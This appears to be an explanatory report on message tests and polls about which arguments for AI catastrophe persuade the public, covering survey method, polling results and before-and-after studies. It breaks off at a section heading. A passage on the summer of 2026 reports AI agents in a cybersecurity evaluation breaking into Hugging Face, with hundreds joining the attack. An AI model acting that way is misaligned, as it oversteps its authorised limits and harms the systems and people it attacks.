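# Survey experiments on which arguments about AI catastrophe persuade the public

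## What a message test is and what it can measure

A message test is a study that shows people one or more messages about an issue and records which they choose, which they like, or whether their answers to survey questions change. Advertisers and political campaigns have used such tests for decades. Tests about AI start from the problem of what to say to the public, who may give thirty seconds of attention to someone warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A message about extinction may sound like science fiction, while one about lost jobs may quickly win support for laws that do little to prevent extinction.

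A message test can measure which message people prefer or whether people answer differently after hearing an argument. A message can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so two studies can reach different conclusions about the extinction argument and both be right. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to choose between 18 messages, and they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children because the messages about extinction came last. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University that had come to hear the extinction argument, and found that the audience's estimates of the danger rose after an hour of argument.

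### Four families of argument

Most of the messages fall into four families. The example sentences here are invented.

- The loss-of-control argument: "Companies are building AI that could outthink us, and nobody knows how to stop it if it turns against us."
- The misuse argument: "With help from AI, a handful of terrorists could make a biological weapon that once took a government laboratory."
- The racing argument: "AI companies are cutting corners on safety because each is afraid a competitor will get there first."
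- The job-loss argument: "AI could take over most office work within a few years, and there is no plan for the people who lose their pay."

These families of argument overlap. A warning that the United States and China are racing towards a war fought with AI is a racing argument, but it also describes a catastrophe. Job loss is a different kind of harm from the other three, and it appears in these tests largely because campaigners want to know whether it is a better way to introduce the subject. The facts in the racing argument also appear in an opposing argument, the race objection, which is that regulation would let a rival, usually China, get ahead.

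Researchers also use the term "framing" for presenting an issue through one aspect of it. For example, a campaigner can present the same law on safety testing as a way to protect children, workers or humanity's survival.

### Random assignment, the control group and the effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a loss-of-control message raises support for a law that requires safety tests before companies release new AI systems. She recruits 2,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 1,000. The first group reads the message and then says whether it supports the law. The second, the control group, reads nothing or something on an unrelated subject, then answers the same question. If 54% of the first group and 50% of the control group support the law, the message's effect is the difference, 4 percentage points.

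A message test decides at random who reads the message. If people could choose for themselves, the worried ones would read it more often, and the researcher would find more support among readers even if the message had no effect. Oxford University Press' *Experimental Research* explains that with random assignment and large enough groups, the two groups are alike on average in every attribute, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between them therefore comes from the message and chance.

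Random assignment determines what each participant reads, which lets a test show whether the message caused the difference. The textbook chapter *Experiments* warns against confusing it with random sampling, which determines who enters the study and therefore whom the result describes. A test can have one without the other. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a set of three survey experiments on messages about bias in AI, recruited 7,867 adults from a commercial panel whose members sign up to answer surveys for rewards, used quotas for age, income, party and other characteristics, and then assigned participants at random. The experiments provide good evidence of what the messages did to those people, but extending the result to all Americans would require assuming that they would respond the same way.

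Chance also affects the result. In a group of 1,000, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The margin on the difference between two such groups is larger, about 4.4 points, because both figures can be off. The 4-point effect in the example is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to a little over 8 points, so the researcher cannot rule out that the message did nothing. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin on the difference shrinks to about 3 points, and the same 4-point effect is distinguishable from zero.

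The margin of error is much larger for small subgroups. *5 key things to know about the margin of error* (Pew Research Center, 2016) gives the example of a subgroup of about 160 people in an election poll, where the margin is 8 points for one candidate's share and 16 points for the gap between two candidates. The margin doubles because both candidates are measured in the same sample, where support that leaves one often goes to the other. A message test compares two separate groups, so the multiplier is about 1.4, and two groups of 160 would give a margin of roughly 11 points. Comparisons between messages have the same problem. If a test ranks ten messages with a thousand readers each, and their effects are a point or two apart, the ranking is mostly due to chance.

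The meaning of a point also depends on the scale. The FrameWorks Institute averages answers to several questions into a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. A 4-point effect on that scale means that the average score moved by 4 points, not that 4 in every 100 people changed sides.

### What a test records

The example used support for a law. A test can record at least four other things.

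Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say a message is. Concern is how worried they say they are, or how likely they think a harm is. Policy support is whether they favour a specific policy. Priority is how high they rank AI among public issues, which political scientists call issue salience. Political action is something they do, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or voting on the issue.

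Questions that measure different outcomes can look alike. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences for AI rules, first asks people to place AI on a seven-point scale from always an opportunity to always a risk, which measures concern. Shortly afterwards it asks, also on a seven-point scale, whether AI requires regulation, which measures support for a policy. Some questions mention one outcome but measure another. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but they had people pick the most and least compelling messages from a set of four. Nobody was offered a petition, so the result measures perceived persuasiveness.

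A message might move one of these and leave the rest where they were. For example, people may find a message very persuasive because it states what they already believe, yet it may change nothing. People may also judge two messages quite differently when both have the same effect. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes experiments in which people read essays supporting policies such as a carbon tax, some written by humans and some by AI models, without being told which were which. Both kinds shifted opinion by about the same amount compared with a control group, but readers credited the human essays with good storytelling and personal experience, and the AI essays with logic and facts.

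Concern about AI and support for regulating it tend to go together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour both slowing its development and banning some of it. This correlation between people does not establish that making someone more worried would make them more likely to support a law. In the same survey, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of regulation. This suggests that a message could make someone more afraid of AI without increasing their support for regulation, if they expect the government to regulate AI badly.

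Priority is harder to shift than support because people can support a law without giving anything up, but AI can rise in a ranking only if something else falls. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a public that broadly favours strong rules on AI but ranks it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Taking action also requires time and a belief that politics is the place to deal with the problem. People in Trippenbach's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

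Even two policy questions on the same subject can produce different results. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment on the racing argument, run by the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 people for it in June 2018, according to the same report's *Executive summary*. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group then went straight to the questions, while three other groups each read a short news article first. One article urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

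The article with the Musk quotation lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The report puts the fall at 27%, which should not be read as 27 percentage points. The article barely changed support for cooperating with China, and the other two articles barely changed either answer. Respondents did not treat military investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. If the researchers had asked only about cooperation, they would have found little effect from any of the articles.

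The centre also checked whether the articles had changed who gave an opinion. If a message pushes unsure people into saying "don't know", the percentages among everyone else can shift without anyone changing their mind. *Appendix C* of the report shows that 12% to 15% of every group gave no opinion on each question, so that did not happen here.

### The designs, and who uses them

Seven designs supply most of the evidence on AI messages.

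- A poll asks people what they think without trying to change it, and shows where opinion stands before any message arrives.
- A before-and-after test asks the same people the same question on either side of a message, and shows who changed their answer but not whether the message was the reason.
- A choice test makes people pick between messages, often by maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which they repeatedly choose the most and least compelling from small sets; it shows which messages people find convincing relative to the others on offer.
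- A controlled experiment compares people who saw a message with a randomly assigned control group, and can show that the message caused a change.
- A two-sided test presents an argument together with the reply to it, such as the race objection, and shows how the argument fares against opposition.
- A campaign ad test puts advertisements or campaign lines in front of voters, and can show whether they shift support for a candidate or a measure.
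- A dial test has participants turn a dial moment by moment as they listen, and shows which sentence won them over or lost them.

Universities run many of the controlled experiments. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and work. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed the plan in advance, which makes it harder to hunt for a favourable result afterwards. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* summarises another university experiment, in which researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people and measured their concern.

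Advocacy groups and campaign pollsters, who often work together, test messages because they intend to use them. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Data for Progress, a polling group, and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, as Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports. Such groups are closer to real campaigns than most academics are, and they ask about things a candidate could say next week. They also take sides, and nothing obliges them to publish unfavorable results.

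### The ceiling problem

If half the control group already supports a law, a message could in principle add 50 points, but if nine in ten support it, no message can add more than 10. This ceiling problem is serious for AI because agreement is already so common. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten Americans called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. A small effect on a question like that may mean that the message was weak, or only that few people were left to persuade.

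Counting how many people agree with a statement can miss much of the change in their views, and the audience at Harvard is an extreme case. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, and the average estimate of the probability of disaster rose by 6 points. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the main speaker and a co-author, so the figures cannot settle how much of the change the argument caused. The Stanford experiments had their strongest effects among people who already supported the policy in question, and a yes-or-no question would have shown no change among them.

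Comparing effects across questions is risky when the questions start from different levels of agreement. Say a job-loss message raises agreement from 85% to 88% on one question, and an extinction message raises it from 50% to 56% on another. The second effect is twice as large, but the first message persuaded a fifth of those who had not agreed, and the second only about an eighth. Dividing each effect by the share who had not agreed doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the 15% who disagreed on the first question are probably harder to persuade than the average person among the 50% who disagreed on the second.

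Researchers can leave more room for a message to raise support by asking harder questions. They can offer a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or state a trade-off, as the Center for the Governance of AI did when it asked about cooperating with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". They can also ask how high a priority AI is, since few people put it at the top of their list. The ceiling limits only gains in support. If eight in ten people favour a measure, a message for it can add at most 20 points, while a good version of the race objection could lower support by up to 80.

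## What polls show people already fear, and how much it matters to them

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them, so a campaigner's message usually reaches someone who already partly agrees with it. Far fewer counted AI among the country's most pressing problems. Both results depend heavily on how pollsters asked the question.

### How worried people are

Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. The poll comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The centre interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error is 2.9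 points.

Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of schools or electricity bills, so other pollsters asked directly about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. A person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can sensibly be concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it, so the 73% includes many people who do not expect it to happen.

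Two other polls asked how large the danger is. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority in The Blaze's headline combines all three groups. Without the people who chose "moderate", a vague term, the figure is 37%. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll of 2,545 adults that the network ran with the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos from 9 to 13 October. In that poll, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

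These results conflict less than the headlines suggest because the questions differ. Around three-quarters of Americans express concern when asked whether AI could threaten human survival, and about a third call the danger large when asked how large it is. Advocates could therefore use a loss-of-control message either to persuade people who accept the possibility to take it seriously, or to get the third who already take it seriously to act.

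### Misuse and loss of control

Extinction ranked last among the risks reported in the ABC poll. The share of people who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for rising economic inequality.

This ranking is a poor guide to whether people fear misuse more than loss of control, because the harms differ so much in size. Hacking happens every day, while human extinction has never happened, so almost anyone would call hacking likelier. The hacking item is also ambiguous, since it covers both a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that breaks in without anyone telling it to.

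Quinnipiac made a better comparison by keeping the harm the same in both options. It asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

Quinnipiac made people choose, so the 33% are those who worry more about autonomous agents, and many of the 52% may worry about them too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because most people can worry about something even if only a third choose it as their greater worry. People who can rate each concern separately often rate several highly. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the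 government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Quinnipiac's 52% reflects the worry about misuse that people already had, not how much a message about it would add. A campaigner would need to know the second before deciding to lead with misuse. Most people have heard that terrorists and criminals could use powerful tools, so hearing it again may change little. The idea that an AI system could act against its makers is less familiar. It might persuade more people because it is new to them, or fewer because they find it far-fetched, and the poll is compatible with either.

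An experiment could find that a misuse message raises worry about misuse from 80% to 82%, while a loss-of-control message raises worry about loss of control from 60% to 68%. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the polls rules them out. The message about the more common fear would then be the less persuasive one. This could be partly because 80% of people were already worried about misuse, which left fewer to persuade.

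The two fears may also lead people to want different policies. Someone afraid of criminals using AI may ask for tougher policing, while someone afraid of autonomous agents may ask for limits on what companies build. A campaign for those limits would gain little from raising the fear of criminals if people conclude that tougher policing is enough. But Quinnipiac found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, so most people with either fear must support that policy.

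### How wording moves the answers

In the spring of 2023, an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov asked about the pause in three differently worded questions and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then put a similar question to 2,444 US adults in April and estimated that 51% were in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral.

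Rethink Priorities changed the question's wording in two ways to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. One YouGov version had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, but Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had. It also briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support.

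That is plausible but unproven. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. The two organisations also drew on different pools of respondents and adjusted their samples differently. To isolate the effect of the wording, one pollster would have to assign the versions at random within a single sample. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all four versions, so the wording affected the size of the majority but hardly affected which side was ahead.

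Support for a pause varies much more across the more recent polls, mainly, it seems, because they offered different answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that published the 2023 letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In the Politico poll, people chose between pausing development and letting it continue; 48% chose the pause, 31% opposed it and 22% were unsure. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

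Support for stopping is 30%, 48% or nearly 65%, depending on the poll. Some of the difference comes from when the polls were taken and who ran them, but the answer options also matter. People who want AI to slow down have to pick "pause" if the only alternative is to carry on, but they can choose "slow down" when it is offered. An advocate for a pause could therefore accurately report that nearly two-thirds of Americans agree with them, while an opponent could accurately report that seven in ten do not.

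Answers about extinction vary with the time frame in the question. In YouGov's 2023 poll, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50.

Average estimates of extinction risk can also mislead. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, report a second Rethink Priorities poll, from June 2023, in which 2,407 adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%. They estimate that half of the population would give a figure below 15%. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled up the average, so a campaign that said "Americans put the chance of extinction at one in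 four" would be accurate about the average but wrong about most Americans. A message test that reports only a change in the average can mislead in the same way, because a few people who go from 10% to 90% can produce that change while everyone else's estimate stays the same.

The way a poll describes AI may affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities mentions Monmouth's description as a possible cause of the gap, since it may bring hostile machines to mind. But Rethink Priorities also gave respondents more gradations of good and harm to choose from, and it does not claim to know which difference was responsible.

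### Concern beside priority

People who express concern about AI in a survey may not think about it much otherwise. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. Two months later, 59% of adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, yet 68% still worried only a little or not at all.

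AI was much more prominent by 2026, but polls still differ widely on how important people think it is. The more a question makes respondents weigh AI against other issues, the less important it appears.

- In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports, 77% of 1,002 registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The question did not set AI against anything else.
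- In the autumn, 44% of registered voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote in the midterm elections. They could say the same of all 16 issues on the list, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) puts AI eleventh, far behind the economy at 84% and healthcare at 68%.
- In January, AI came 29th of 39 issues in a survey of 8,559 people by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research (2026).
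- Between 29 May and 3 June, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their two most important issues, and 6% named AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

The last poll also asked about extinction, and 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. More than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues.

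Fear of extinction also does not appear to be the main reason people name AI. If 6% named it and about 2% did so while expecting extinction, roughly two-thirds of those who put AI at the top had something else in mind, perhaps jobs or children. Rounding could shift that estimate a good deal, since the 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers. But if it is roughly right, people who name AI as a top issue are only slightly more likely than everyone else to expect extinction.

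Jain's headline goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. They could list only two issues, and with prices high, that left little room for anything else. They may also have left out a danger because they think it is decades away or that politicians can do nothing about it. The poll did not establish which explanation is right, and the difference matters to anyone writing a message. The message should argue that the danger is near if people think it is remote, but a more frightening message could make things worse if they think nothing can be done.

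There is some sign that AI is becoming a higher priority. Blue Rose found that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue it tracked, though it started so low that it still ranked 29th. AI ranked eleventh in Pew's autumn poll, but on a list less than half as long. That put it a little over two-thirds of the way down Pew's list, compared with about three-quarters of the way down Blue Rose's, and since the lists contain different issues, this small difference means little.

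### What changed over the summer of 2026

The loss-of-control argument received a great deal of publicity that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slower pace. The Blaze reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Public First was interviewing people for Politico while these warnings were in the news.

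Several pollsters asked before and after the summer's events whether AI is advancing too quickly, and their results show no jump in worry. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. In between, YouGov (2026) found 71% on 9 to 11 May and 65% about three weeks later, with a similar but not identical question. That 6-point drop came before any of the summer's events and is larger than the difference between February and September. Quinnipiac repeated its own question and found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it describes as little changed since March.

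Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters in a December 2025 survey were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier.

The summer may have had an effect that these polls missed. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast could become far more frightened and still give the same answer to the question about pace. Quinnipiac's question about daily life has the same weakness. President Trump also called the warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News, and cited China as a reason not to slow down. If the break-in raised worry and the president lowered it, polls taken before and after would show only the net change.

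A rise would have been just as hard to interpret. Suppose an advocacy group had run advertisements about loss of control in August, and worry had risen by 5 points in September. The advertisements, the break-in or Amodei's essay might have caused the rise. The advertisements might also have worked only because people had just heard about the break-in. Events and messages are hard to separate here even in principle. Amodei's essay was both, and most people learned of the break-in through news reports, which are messages about AI. Campaigners could then use the break-in as evidence.

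A controlled experiment avoids the problem because the control group has seen the same news as the treatment group. The summer's events can still change the size of the effect. Once newspapers have made the loss-of-control argument for weeks, many people in the control group have already heard it, so a test in October may find a smaller effect than the same test would have found in May.

### Data centers and the exit polls

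AI came up in the November 2026 midterm elections mostly through data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition to them rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

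These two findings may come from the same poll. In 2025, the research company SSRS ran a single voter poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC (CBS News, 2025), and the networks may have shared one again in 2026.

One clear advantage of an exit poll over the other polls here is that it covers people who voted. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that the SSRS poll combines thousands of interviews from before election day with interviews at polling places, and that the pollsters later adjust the results to match the actual vote. This adjustment corrects the share who backed each candidate, but the 23% who said "crucial" can't be corrected in the same way because there is no official count of why people voted as they did.

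CBS found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and that most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area but still mainly voted Republican. The poll can show which opinions and votes went together, but it is harder to tell whether data centers changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat who is angry about a nearby data center may sincerely call the issue crucial but would have voted Democratic anyway.

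*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article in The Conversation by a group of survey researchers, reports on their August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This makes party loyalty a less likely explanation, but anger at Trump or at large technology companies, for example, could still have produced both the opposition and the voting plans. The ballot measures are firmer evidence because people voted directly on data centers. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures to limit data centers that the researchers counted.

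Even so, people may vote against a data center for reasons other than fear of dangerous AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their jobs, along with rising energy prices. When the researchers in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Some people may fear losing control of AI without mentioning it, but these answers suggest that votes against data centers mostly reflect worries about water, noise and electricity rather than support for the loss-of-control argument.

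## Asking people before and after they read an argument

In one before-and-after test, 20% of participants from the American public raised their estimate of the danger from AI. In another, 33% of the audience at Harvard did. In a third study, researchers asked people only after they had read about the risks whether they had become more concerned, and 79% said yes. The differences between these figures are due at least as much to who took part and how the researchers asked as to the arguments.

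### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe, and wanted to know whether the ones they thought weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They ran four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Grace reported the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. She calls the survey small and scrappy, and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

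Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The survey introduced all eleven as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but one was a sham that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

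In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability both times, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. Among people who read a real argument, the average probability rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were fairly high overall, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

Grace reports no significance test, so the following calculation is not hers. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If the arguments had no effect, each of those 175 people would have been equally likely to move either way, and we would expect about 88 to move up, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The actual 100 is about 1.9 standard deviations higher. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). That is just above the usual 5% threshold, but the published percentages are rounded, so the exact p-value could fall on either side.

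Results also depended on whether people answered with a slider, typed a number or pressed a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more, both up and down. Grace suggests this is probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Someone who sets the slider to 23% and later to 27% counts as having moved up, but may only have forgotten the first number. Buttons can hide small slips, but they also hide some real changes, since someone who goes from 6% to 20% would press the 5–25% button both times.

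People with buttons also gave much lower estimates before reading anything. According to Young, the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. To calculate averages, AI Impacts counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. Someone who went from 4% to 6% would therefore be counted as rising 9 points, so the average rise of 1.3 points is a rough figure.

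### Which arguments did best

Grace described the three arguments that raised people's estimates most as being about normal human processes getting out of hand. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each one in a few short logical steps. The first is that people with much more power may choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic. The second is that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. The third is that events will move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices.

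Three arguments about AI as a new kind of agent ranked next. They were about AI as a second species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and people handing most decisions to AI because it makes better ones. Three others ranked near the bottom: that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that anything with very large impacts carries large risks, and that AI will intensify harmful competition. The sham argument about music ranked third from last, above two of the real arguments, and expert opinion came last.

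Each argument had only about 45 readers, too few to conclude from these results that misuse arguments work better than loss-of-control arguments, or that racing arguments barely work at all. At the overall rates, about 9 of the 45 would raise their estimate and 7 would lower it, a net gain of 2 people, with a standard deviation of about 4 from chance alone. Even if all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, the highest net gain would typically be about 12 people above the lowest. These figures are again calculated from the published percentages, not reported by the survey. Average changes in probability are no more reliable. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and a single answer like that lowers the average for 45 people by more than half a percentage point.

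The wording also limits what we can conclude from the ranking about the four families of argument. The racing argument was an abstract statement about competition producing results nobody wants, and did not mention AI companies cutting corners on safety. A racing message written for a campaign might do much better.

Expert opinion may have come last because the argument included low probability estimates. In the published version, typical experts put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' post pointed out that this gives people a number to move towards. Since the median estimate was 11%, at least half of the participants had started above 5%, and for them, trusting the experts meant lowering their estimate, so the argument could have come last even if it persuaded people completely. A test of whether expert warnings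 cause concern would need to leave out the numbers or ask about worry instead of probability.

The sham argument did much better on the other measure, with the third-highest rating for being compelling. Grace counts this against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. But participants rated only how compelling the argument was, and "AI will change how people make music" is a good argument for its own conclusion. They may have been rating how well it supported that conclusion. All eleven average ratings also fell between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the differences between them were small. A high rating on this measure was weak evidence that an argument had made anyone more worried.

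### What happened when the survey listed counterarguments

In the first of the four polls, however, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This confused Grace and Young until they considered that the first poll had listed counterarguments under each argument. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and estimates rose overall.

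The first poll's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If people were equally likely to move up or down, 28 of them would split 21 to 7 or more unevenly only about once in 80 tries. The share who moved up was nearly the same with counterarguments (18% in the first poll) as without (20% in the main poll). The share who moved down differed much more, at 53% in the first poll and 15% in the main one.

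The counterarguments plausibly caused this, but the survey did not assign them at random. Each poll had different participants and ran at a different time, and the two polls besides the first and the main one had only about 30 participants in total. The counterarguments also went unanswered, an advantage opponents rarely get in a real debate. For example, one published counterargument to the claim that AI would dominate humans as a more intelligent species is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. A controlled test of opposing arguments could show whether such responses cancel the counterarguments' effect.

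### The Harvard audience

The people at Harvard also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held the event with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

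Before and after reading the argument, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median is the answer of the 45th person when all 89 are in order, and only a few people need to cross the 60% line to move it into the next range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

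People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Estimates before the event were similar whatever people's familiarity, so starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain why the experts stayed put. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to newcomers but not to experts. But only ten people described themselves as experts, so the 20% who moved down were two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers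 seem easier to persuade than they were.

Random slips in answering cannot explain the overall rise, because they would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised. The wish to agree with the speaker is harder to rule out. The audience had just spent an hour with Soares and knew which answer he hoped for, and an anonymous survey does not entirely remove the pressure to give it. Kestin and Soares argue that people really changed their minds, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. That is weak evidence, since people who wanted to agree with the speaker could just as easily have reported more confidence.

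The people who answered both surveys may also differ from the rest of the audience. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 89 of those answered the second. Some of the 40 who did not may have been unconvinced and left early. If so, the rise among the 89 overstates how much the event changed the views of the whole audience.

### "Are you more concerned now?"

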